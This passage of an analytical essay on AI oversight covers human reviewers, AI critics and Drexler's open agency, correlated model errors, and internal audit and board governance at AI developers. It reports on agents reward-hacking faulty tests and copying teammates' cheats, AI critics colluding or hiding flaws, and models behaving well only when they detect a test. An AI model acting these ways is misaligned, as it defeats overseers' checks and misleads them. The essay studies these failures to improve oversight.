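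The second charge would hold even if reviewers became very good at their work. A perfect reviewer of face matches would make it easier to defend a surveillance programme that many residents never wanted. The first charge describes average performance well, and the later experiments with chatbots support it. People override badly on average, but Green is too quick to conclude that they therefore offer little protection. A reviewer who lowers average accuracy can still be worth having if the few errors she stops are catastrophic. Green also accepts that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, so an official may decide better with the system than without it and still be a poor check on it.

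### When the reviewer knows something the system does not

People sometimes catch an AI system's errors. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare program in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the program's errors. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine also cites drivers who took over from an autonomous car in time and the millions of users who have noticed ChatGPT inventing facts.

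People reviewing AI decisions often have information that the system lacks. A driver can see the road, and a caseworker may know the family. Recchia and colleagues found signs of this when they reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using a chatbot outperformed both people alone and the chatbot alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the chatbot were less likely to get the answer right. The best explanation may be that people answered for themselves when they knew the subject and otherwise accepted what the chatbot told them. People can improve on a model's answers this way only while they have information it lacks, and that advantage shrinks as models improve.

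*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) argues that some judgements will always need outside information, however capable the system is. Suppose two runs of an AI system leave identical records, but in one the system kept to its goal and in the other it drifted from it. A monitor that reads only the record must give the same verdict on both, so it will be wrong about one of them. Adding more monitors that read the same record doesn't help. Similarly, a reviewer can't tell whether a cited paper exists by rereading the bibliography, and has to check the published literature. When the consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government a report containing an invented quotation from a court judgment, the error came to light only after a university researcher alerted the media.

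Li and colleagues call the point at which outside information or judgement enters a system an anchor. They also calculate how far apart the anchors can be on a long task. If each step is correct with probability at least p, given that the earlier ones were, then L steps in a row are all correct with probability at least p to the power L. To keep that figure at or above a target τ, the longest permissible stretch between checks is

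L* = ln τ / ln p, rounded down

If each step is 95% reliable, checks must come at least every 13 steps to keep the chance of an error-free run between them at 50% or more. A 100-step task therefore needs eight checks. If each check corrects 99% of errors and never spoils correct work, the chance that at least one check leaves an error in place is at most 3.8%.

The 99% figure is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. With a reviewer who corrects 80% of errors, like the checkers at the bank, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 56%. With one who corrects 37.5%, like Recchia's first group, the limit rises to about 95%. The formula also leaves out the fact that real reviewers spoil some good work. Li and colleagues accept that a human check may not work, and want designers to measure how well it works in each deployment.

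Their argument therefore supports human review less than it may seem to. A program can also supply the outside information, for example by searching the literature for a missing paper. They think people are indispensable for authorising and revising a system's goals. This follows partly from their decision to consider only AI systems that serve human purposes under goals set by an authorised person or institution. Their argument is a good reason to keep people in charge of what a system is for, but it gives little reason to have someone review every output.

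### What stays out of the reviewer's sight

Some failures show up only across many cases. An official who reviews job applications one at a time can find nothing wrong with any single decision, even though the system rejects too many women. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends at least three layers of oversight. One person corrects individual outputs as they appear, another monitors overall results over days or weeks and can have the system retrained or redesigned, and a compliance officer makes sure the organisation meets its legal duties. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct a report on one patient while a safety officer checks whether the software has become less accurate over time.

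Model deception is even harder to catch. Most of the people who outperformed GPT-3.5 noticed contradictions or probed it from several angles. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a competent deceiver or a model that is consistently mistaken. A reviewer would also struggle to discover what a developer has concealed, because much of what she knows about the system's weaknesses comes from the provider's instructions.

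Reviewers usually work for the organisation whose decisions they review, so they are likely to end up serving its interests. The European Data Protection Supervisor notes that operators may hold back from overriding a system for fear of the consequences if it turns out to have been right. If they accept a bad recommendation, they can blame the system. Outside reviewers may be more independent but unable to change decisions. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set school-leaving grades, and about 40% of students got lower results than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group could not change how the regulator used the algorithm.

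A human reviewer can refuse to go along with an abuse of command, which is her one advantage over any software. Her ability to refuse preserves a little of the commander's old dependence on willing soldiers and officials, which Ball expects automation to remove. But the commander appoints the reviewers, and an automated system needs far fewer of them than an army needs soldiers.

### Repairs

Researchers have tried several ways to make reviewers better, mostly in laboratories.

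| Repair | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer decides before seeing the AI's answer | Experiments Green cites | Can improve joint decisions |
| Reviewer reads arguments for both answers | Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | No overall gain, but more correct answers when the AI was wrong |
| AI suggests what to research | Recchia and colleagues, second experiment | No gain, and slightly worse results in the first wave of participants |
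| System explains its output | Experiments Green cites | No better use of advice, and sometimes more trust in wrong advice |
| Training on automation bias | Studies Green cites | Reduces the bias without removing it |
| Bonus for good questioning | Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | No detectable effect |
| Power to overrule | American courts, in studies Green cites | Judges use it, often with worse results |
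| Lighter workload | Studies linking mental load to automation bias | Plausible, but these do not test it as a remedy |
| Planted errors | Experiments that fix the AI's error rate in advance | Measures how many errors people miss; effect on alertness unknown |

Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer is among the more promising remedies, because they must form a view the AI has not influenced. But participants in both of Recchia's experiments recorded their own answer first and still moved strongly towards the model's. Because every participant answered first, the experiments cannot show whether they would have deferred even more otherwise. A first judgement probably helps most when the reviewer knows enough to be confident in it, and these participants did little better than chance on their own.

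The result for opposing arguments is also tentative, because the gain on wrong answers comes from an analysis the researchers had not planned. If it holds up, opposing arguments would suit work in which missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm. Some participants also knew they could earn £6, but only if an AI model became more accurate by imitating how they questioned GPT-3.5. This is a weak test of incentives and gives little evidence of what would happen if a reviewer's career depended on the errors she found.

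Reviewers need the power to overrule the machine, as the Ofqual case shows, but the American courts show that this power is not enough. The rules for using it also matter. Allegheny County requires staff to justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. Green thinks this requirement deserves study. It might discourage careless overrides, but if nobody has to justify agreeing with the machine, it also makes agreement the easier choice.

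An employer could plant a few outputs known to be wrong in a reviewer's normal queue and count how many she catches. This would solve much of the problem of proof that Laux and Ruschemeier describe, because it would produce many decisions with known right answers. It would also let the employer reward reviewers for catching errors. As with red-teaming, though, the count covers only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

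### Approving the arrangement before anyone uses it

Green proposes making the main check a two-stage review of the decision to adopt a system, rather than an official's review of the system's decisions. He does not want to remove people and let the algorithms run alone.

In the first stage, the agency must justify in writing its use of the algorithm. Some uses should be forbidden, and Green would include facial recognition by police. For the rest, the agency asks how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in rigorous, open testing. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy. If it needs little judgement and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can decide with little human involvement, since too much might make the results worse. In mixed cases, people should decide alone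 unless research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

The agency also has to show that its overseers can do their job. Green would start with laboratory experiments on ordinary people, which are quick and cheap, and then repeat them with the officials who would use the system. He also wants a plan for monitoring the arrangement after the agency adopts it.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency may not use the algorithm until it has approval. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's consent before using surveillance technology. The council discusses their reports at a public meeting. State and federal agencies could instead publish their plans, take comments and explain how they responded.

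Before the AI Act became law, a writer in The Parliament Magazine wanted it to require randomised trials of human oversight for each high-risk use. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the "gold standard" would be to test every oversight scheme for automation bias, but they doubt that European lawmakers would accept the cost. They propose instead that the Act's technical standards refer to the latest research, so that the requirements change as knowledge improves.

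Before a system is adopted, Green's procedure could catch many problems that a person reviewing individual decisions cannot. The Detroit police would have had to publicly defend a system with a 96% error rate. A trial with real officials would show whether they share the mistake of deferring to the system, which no single case can reveal. An elected council can also reject a system because residents object to its purpose, which a caseworker has no authority to do.

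Its main weakness before adoption is that the agency that wants the system writes the report. Council members may lack the skill to see what is missing, and a vendor may also withhold unfavourable test results from the agency. Officials who know they are in a trial will probably be more careful than on a busy day two years later. A general-purpose AI model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass both stages.

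More can go wrong afterwards. Green himself cites evidence that judges' use of risk scores changes over time. The vendor may also update the system, and the world may change. Li and colleagues point out that the right answer for a given kind of case can shift while the cases themselves look the same, so monitoring only the incoming cases will not detect the shift.

Green's monitoring plan is meant to deal with this, partly by tracking overrides to look for racial disparities. But the agency would be collecting evidence against its own decision, so it would have little incentive to look hard. A log of overrides also shows only how often officials disagreed with the system. To find out how often they were right, someone has to establish the correct decision in a sample of cases, including those in which the official and the system agreed.

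## Can AI systems check one another?

A person who reviews an AI system's output has limited time and, as systems improve, may know less than the system does. A second AI system could read everything the first one produces and be just as expert. But any doubt about whether the first system is honest applies to the second as well.

The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) that people can get trustworthy results from AI systems they don't trust if they divide the work among many systems that compete and look for one another's mistakes. He says the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea around 1990.

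### Four roles instead of one agent

Drexler's model has four roles: proposing plans, choosing between them, executing the chosen plan and overseeing the work. People choose the plan with advice from AI, and AI systems fill the other roles. Drexler thinks the model works best for long tasks that need many skills, such as building a factory.

Suppose a company wants to make batteries. It gives several AI models its budget, deadline and production target, and asks each for a plan. One model suggests converting an old car plant, and another suggests building on cheap land by a river. Other models compete to find faults in these plans, and one discovers that the river floods. The company's directors then choose a plan, with help from AI advisers that point out problems and explain the options. Specialised AI agents each carry out a small part of the plan, such as designing the drains or ordering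 the machinery, with a separate budget and deadline for each part. Separate systems monitor spending, the schedule and legal compliance, and report to the directors, who can revise the plan.

The company could instead tell one powerful agent to build the factory. That agent might have goals nobody gave it, such as gaining power. Its plan might exist only inside it, in a form nobody could read. It would carry out the plan and report on its own work, so the directors might learn about the floods only if it told them.

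In what Drexler calls an open agency, the goal is a request that people can change. The plan has to be explicit because other systems must follow it. The model that suggested the riverside site doesn't carry out the plan or judge its progress, so it has little opportunity to pursue a hidden aim. Each role is defined by its job rather than by the machine that does it, and Drexler accepts that very powerful models could fill any of them.

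The critics in this arrangement can be as skilled as the planners, and explicit plans let them see at least what the planners wrote down. People keep the authority to stop the project. The critics' incentive has to come from their training. Holden Karnofsky's *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, published on Cold Takes, explains how this might work, under the name "AI checks and balances". Developers could train one system to give answers that people rate highly, and reward another for showing that a highly rated answer is misleading.

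He also gives an example from computer security. A system with hidden aims that finds a security flaw might save the flaw for later. A system rewarded only for finding and patching flaws has more to gain by reporting them, especially if it scores well only by finding flaws its rivals missed. This is close to the personal motive Madison wanted each official to have. But developers decide what to reward, and a developer that wants quick approvals can train a lenient critic, which would be a form of capture.

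### Drexler's case against collusion

Karnofsky warns that the method fails if AI systems coordinate against people. An auditor with hidden aims might do best by not reporting the worst problems it finds. Drexler thinks designers can prevent such collusion. He asks what would make it a losing strategy even for a selfish and extremely capable system, and lists six conditions that help systems collude and six opposite conditions that disrupt collusion.

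| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | What a designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Many actors | Ask many systems for plans and criticism |
| Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless everyone joins in | Let any one critic raise an objection |
| Similar actors | Diverse actors | Use different systems and give them opposing objectives |
| Free communication | Few, limited channels | Decide which systems may exchange information |
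| Repeated decisions with visible actions | Single decisions with little visible | Give a fixed model each problem afresh, without its history |
| Shared knowledge of all these circumstances | No such shared knowledge | Teach each system what its task requires and often leave out the rest |

The conditions depend on one another. Suppose ten critics notice the flood risk, and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten keep quiet is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If they are copies that always make the same choice, the chance is 80%, the same as for a single critic.

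Drexler argues that designers already have practical reasons to choose most of the disruptive conditions. For example, competing proposals produce better plans, and limiting communication avoids unwanted dependencies. Designers can easily control how many systems they use, what each one does, which of them exchange information and what they remember. Diversity and ignorance are harder to arrange, because general-purpose models learn from much of the same public text.

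Eric Drexler disputes the claim that highly capable AI systems will inevitably collude, so he needs to show only that some arrangement would prevent it. In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, he says that dismissing promising approaches requires "something like a theorem". Commenter Adam Jermyn objects that people also have to decide which approaches to pursue. Jermyn thinks copies of the same model are reasonably likely to collude, and that nobody yet knows how to stop them. Drexler agrees that copies need careful handling, but says deliberate diversity can "almost guarantee" that AI systems fail to align with one another.

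Jermyn's objection matters more to an institution. A company that relies on AI critics needs to know whether its own critics would stay silent, and it can't learn that from the fact that a safe arrangement exists somewhere. Karnofsky also worries that future systems might coordinate so well that using one to supervise another becomes hopeless. Drexler says his argument applies no matter how intelligent the systems are, but it depends on the designer's restrictions holding, and a more capable system is more likely to find a gap the designer overlooked.

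### Different models, same mistakes

AI systems can also miss the same problem without colluding. If every critic overlooks the flood risk, the directors will hear no objection, just as if the critics had agreed to hide it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models both answered wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. If that trend has continued, today's models share more errors than the ones in the study.

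*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

A panel of AI judges may therefore contain much less independent opinion than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and marked them against the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. With that correlation, the bank's second checker would cut the bad outputs that pass from 4 to about 2, instead of to 0.8. Kohli converts the correlation into a number of independent votes with a standard formula from statistics:

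n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind cannot raise this above 1/r, or about 2.6.

Kohli estimates that a majority of nine independent judges would have been right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72% of the time, almost the same as its best member. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong about 29 of those. Some of these errors are debatable, because people also disagreed about many of the sentences. But the panel was again worth only about two independent votes on a different task, choosing the better of two AI answers.

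People's errors seem to be less alike than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The typical range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

AI judges also favour models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark the answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

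Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a cheaper, faster kind of AI judge tended to be wrong in the same places. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that disagreement between judges can't reveal an error they all share.

These results count against a panel that votes, but Drexler's critics don't have to vote. One critic that mentions the floods is enough to alert the directors. For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian test, at least one model had the right answer. The directors would still have to recognise the right objection, and a large group of critics will also raise many mistaken ones. Kohli's nine judges also all had the same prompt, and a model told to attack a plan might notice things that a neutral judge misses.

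### When agents see each other cheat

AI agents increasingly work in teams and build on one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether cheating spreads through such teams. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and fixed the design and main analysis of each experiment in advance.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty, so correct code would always fail. Agents had instructions not to get around the tests and to report a task they could not complete. Agents cheated by making their code pass the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test required.

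When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code and see whether the tests had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

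Rejecting a cheat often did not stop other agents from copying it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 cheated too, even though the cheat they saw was nearly always marked as rejected.

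Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours, and one agent in each network was planted to cheat in every round. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

How far this counts against Drexler depends on which of his conditions the experiments met.

| Condition that helps collusion | Did it hold in Vaid's experiments? |
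|---|---|
| Few actors | No in the networks, which had 256 agents, though some teams had only four |
| Partial collusion is enough | Yes, since an agent's cheat passed the test whatever its teammates did |
| Similar actors | Yes in experiments 1 to 14, which all used one OpenAI model |
| Free communication | Largely in teams, which shared a record, but less so in the networks |
| Repeated decisions with visible actions | Agents could usually see earlier work, but only some experiments had several rounds |
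| Shared knowledge of all these circumstances | Partly, since agents had the same rules and teammates could read the same record |

Most of the conditions that help collusion were at least partly present, so the experiments do not test Drexler's model as a whole. The agents also didn't need to collude, because a teammate's cheat gave them a method that worked and an "accepted" label suggested that they were allowed to use it.

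Using many agents gave little protection, probably because they were all copies of one model. When Vaid tried other models, seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, from 9% to 86%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times. Mixing different models can stop cheating from spreading, but a designer can't assume that one company's models will always be more honest. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

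Memory also affected how often agents cheated, as Drexler would expect. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

The reviewer experiment supports Drexler more than it first appears to. The reviewer was the same model as the workers, yet it rejected nearly every cheat, which suggests that giving a model a different job can make it a useful check on its own copies. If people had used only the code it approved, hardly any of the cheats it reviewed would have reached them. Its rejections did not deter other agents, but the rejected code stayed in the record, where they could copy it. Vaid suggests testing whether removing that code would stop the cheats from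 spreading.

Honest agents could also limit the damage if they spoke up early. In one experiment, agents saw the unlabelled work of six teammates, one of whom had cheated. Without a warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

The study counts more against Drexler's claim that practical needs will lead designers to choose the safer conditions. Agents in a team are useful partly because they can read each other's work, and running many copies of one model is simpler than combining several models. A company that wanted the protections Drexler describes would have to give up some of these advantages.

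### Choosing between plans that nobody fully understands

Even if the critics are honest and independent, people still have to choose the plan. Karnofsky compares these people to an eight-year-old who asks one adult to find out whether another is lying. If the adults disagree, the child may not be able to tell who is right.

Drexler replies in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that large projects already work this way. No single person understands everything about a spacecraft, yet people build spacecraft that reach the Moon. Managers compare options, give specialists limited tasks and revise the plan when something goes wrong. He expects AI systems to be easier to steer than employees, who have ambitions of their own.

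Every part of a spacecraft has a human engineer who understands it, and a doubtful manager can ask another engineer. But if AI systems design parts that no person can follow, people will have to rely on other AI systems to explain them. Recchia and colleagues tentatively found that opposing arguments help people catch wrong answers. This is slightly encouraging, but choosing between two answers is much simpler than choosing a factory plan.

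A commenter on *The Open Agency Model*, the essay in which Drexler describes the roles, raises another difficulty: choosing one plan out of four billion conveys only 32 bits of information about what people want, while a detailed plan contains many thousands of bits. The commenter would rather have people compare two plans at a time, with their answers used to improve the next plans. The objection is less serious than it seems from these numbers, because the original request can already include pages of requirements.

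Another commenter points out that a system can drift in a harmful direction even if all its parts behave well, as companies full of decent people sometimes do. At the battery factory, every agent might meet its deadline and stay within budget while the project as a whole moved away from what the directors wanted. Monitors that check only spending and milestones would miss this, so somebody would also have to ask whether the factory still served its purpose.

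### People who build a single agent anyway

Commenters also doubt that an open agency could move quickly enough to defeat a dangerous single agent, which can act without waiting for a group to decide. A company or an army could also be tempted to build such an agent because it is faster.

According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Drexler's 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he assumes that someone will eventually build a self-improving agent, but hopes that by then people will have other highly capable AI systems to help detect and contain it. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he proposes that AI systems compete in simulated conflicts, some looking for ways to attack and others for ways to stop the attacks, so that defences can be in place early.

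This reply depends on the defenders having a head start and using it well. Drexler concedes that this may require cooperation between people that is hard to achieve. Dividing the roles cannot secure that cooperation, because a check does not bind people who never adopted it.

It also does little to restrain the people who choose the plans, who Drexler warns might be incompetent, irresponsible or malicious. A government could ask competing planners and critics for the best way to arrest its opponents, and the critics would make the plan more effective. When a developer uses AI critics to examine its own models, it receives their reports and can fix a dangerous flaw or keep quiet about it.

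## What can a developer's internal checks catch?

A company's response to a report of a dangerous flaw depends on who reads it and whom they answer to. Banks have a similar problem with traders, who can earn more by taking risks and so have a reason to play the risks down. Many banks employ some people to challenge the traders and others to test whether those challenges work.

### The three lines model

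Risk managers call this arrangement the three lines model. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) worked out how an AI company could use it. The first line is the research and product teams, who build the models and are responsible for finding and reducing their risks. The second is a risk team, lawyers and compliance staff, who help the builders and question their decisions. The third is an internal audit team, which tests whether the controls work but runs none of them itself.

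Internal audit reports to the board of directors, which can replace the company's executives. Most directors work part-time and learn about risks mainly from those executives, who may tell the directors what they want to hear. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) explains that the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, while the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust the risk officer's reports.

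The model spread quickly after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators began to recommend it. In a 2021 survey that Schuett cites, 88% of heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland said their companies used it. But he found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The nearest evidence concerns internal audit alone. For example, a survey of 37 audit heads at multinationals in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of other units. But managers may perceive less risk after an audit even if the actual risk hasn't fallen.

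### One skipped test

Suppose a developer's rules require staff to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and to repeat the test whenever they retrain the model. Two weeks before a launch, engineers retrain the model to make it better at chemistry. Repeating the test would take three weeks. The research lead decides the earlier result is good enough and marks the test as passed on the launch form.

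When a model changes after a test, the engineers who normally run that test know at once if nobody has repeated it. They have the access and skill to run it again, and the authority to halt a launch if the company lets any of them do so. But they have a reason not to speak up, because a delay would upset the person who writes their performance reviews. The company could depend less on their courage by programming its release system to block any model without a test result for that exact version.

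The risk team receives the form. If its members accept the tick, both signatures rest on one person's judgement. If they ask for the test records, they will see that the test came before the retraining. Critics whom Schuett cites warn that risk staff may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them. They may also lack the expertise to argue with a researcher who says the retraining couldn't have affected the result. If they still object, they may be unable to stop the launch themselves, and their boss will have to persuade the chief executive or go to the board.

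Internal auditors often arrive later. Suppose the company's rules require 20 such tests a year, and the auditors pick five at random and compare the launch forms with the computer records. If the research lead skipped one test, the auditors have a 25% chance of finding out. If he skipped six, the chance is 87%. This kind of audit is much better at exposing a habit than a single lapse. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings and interview staff to find out whether people are only ticking boxes. Auditors who sat in on launch meetings might catch a single lapse before release.

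Once the board knows, it can have the test repeated, withdraw the model or replace the research lead's boss. By then, customers may have been using the model for months.

Three lines therefore give much less protection than three independent checkers would. Everyone starts from a form that one person filled in, so they will all share his error unless somebody checks the test records. The research lead may also have skipped the test partly because he expected the risk team to object if the test mattered. Sagan described this kind of shirking among guards at nuclear plants.

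### Fitting audits to an AI company

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of the model itself, the systems around it and the company's decision-making. An audit of the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce specialists and goes out of date fast because people keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards. An audit of the systems covers matters such as who can access an unreleased model and whether anyone would notice a theft. An audit of decision-making examines who can approve a launch and who can overrule a warning. It is the cheapest of the three, and its findings stay valid longest.

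In the invented case, auditors who repeated the biological test would learn whether this model was dangerous, but they would discover that the launch forms were unreliable only if they also looked at how the company approves launches. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was auditing that process at frontier developers. Outside checks concentrated on what particular models could do and on security certificates.

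Timing is another difficulty. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a company that audited its launch process once a year could release three models between audits. More frequent audits would take up more of the safety teams' time. Auditors also need to see secret material, and every additional person with access might leak or steal it. A company can reduce this risk by having auditors work in a secure room or limiting how long they have access.

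Schuett adds that few people know both AI and auditing. He also warns that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. Audits also slow things down. He thinks an internal auditor would probably have found flaws in some of the methods OpenAI used to assess GPT-4, which could have delayed the release by weeks or months. But a delay can be in the company's own interest. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration.

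### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Elon Musk's xAI. They agreed to set up four layers of checks:

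- controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls as well
- an independent committee of the board that hears from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed

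This is close to the banking model, with the external auditor added. The main difference is that the accord has no separate layer for a risk team. The internal checkers could also do that team's job by questioning each launch as it comes up, but they would then share responsibility for the launches and later audit their own advice.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulation. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. It had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, naming SpaceX, another Musk company, in place of xAI.

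| Deadline | Commitment | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team is separate from the people who run the controls |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must be working |
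| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How demanding the minimum is |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of directors to check that the company is complying | Whether the committee meets |

Oddly, the auditors may start work a month before the companies have standards to measure themselves against. A company could meet every deadline and still release a model in February after skipping a test, because hiring an auditor does not oblige it to wait for the findings.

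The dates are still useful because outsiders can check them. On 1 January, anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. The task force also has some informal power. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force has told developers to disclose incidents.

### Boards and trusts

The last layer of the accord depends on directors who can make a chief executive act against his wishes. OpenAI's board tried this on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman. The board governed the nonprofit that controlled the company, so its duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. The directors said that Altman had not been consistently candid with them, but gave the public no details. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed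 him lost their seats.

The episode is a limited test of how a board handles a dangerous model, because a law firm that later reviewed it for OpenAI concluded that it was caused by a breakdown of trust, not by worries about product safety. But it shows that the board's legal authority was not enough to check the chief executive. Ball counts a ruler's dependence on willing subordinates as a check on power, but at OpenAI the need for willing staff protected the chief executive from the board.

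The directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld information from them and even lied. Schuett thinks it is hard to tell whether an internal audit team would have changed anything. Such a team might at least have given the directors documents that confirmed or dispelled their suspicions. If the documents had confirmed them, the directors would have had something to show the staff.

OpenAI has since changed its structure. In October 2025 its main business became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose along with its shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general published at the time, the foundation's safety and security committee can halt the release of a model, which is more authority than any auditor has. But the committee can't act on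 a skipped test it doesn't know about, and when the new structure began, largely the same people sat on the foundation's board and the company's.

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, gives similar powers to a Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares to the public, the trustees can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. They are supposed to be independent and have no financial stake in the company. After the sale, the seven founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

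The trust's power in a dispute is uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, with no particular focus on AI safety. The trust's governing agreement is not public. As of early October, according to loops (2026) in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the trust had filled only three of its four seats on the seven-seat board. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break a tie. The trust could regain its majority by filling the empty seat.

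The trust is meant to keep Anthropic's managers in check, but its power over the board also exempts the company from a rule with much the same aim. That power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, as KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains, so the company doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister, on its nominating committee.

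Anthropic's board already has a safety and risk committee, with two members chosen by the trust. One runs the drug company Novartis and the other is a former Trump White House official. They have reasons to be independent of the founders, but they will probably need someone else to tell them whether a test of a model was any good.

Trustees with no shares gain nothing from a risky launch, which removes one bad incentive. But Madison also wanted officials to have a personal motive to resist, and trustees who let a launch go ahead have little to lose except their reputations. The company's legal form doesn't supply that motive either. It lets directors forgo profit for the public's sake, but experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure the public benefit. In the AP report, published by ABC News as *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*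 (2026), the political scientist Sarah Kreps says the real test will come if that benefit becomes costly.

### Rules that a company writes for itself

Frontier developers also publish safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if a model has them. The three lines can check a developer's work against its framework, and skipping the test would probably have breached such a framework.

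Companies' rules for when to run new tests as they scale up their models have differed considerably. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) compared them by effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. OpenAI required tests at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. Some thresholds were also vague. Anthropic had yet to specify which abilities would put a model in the fourth of its risk levels, although it expected to build such a model within two years.

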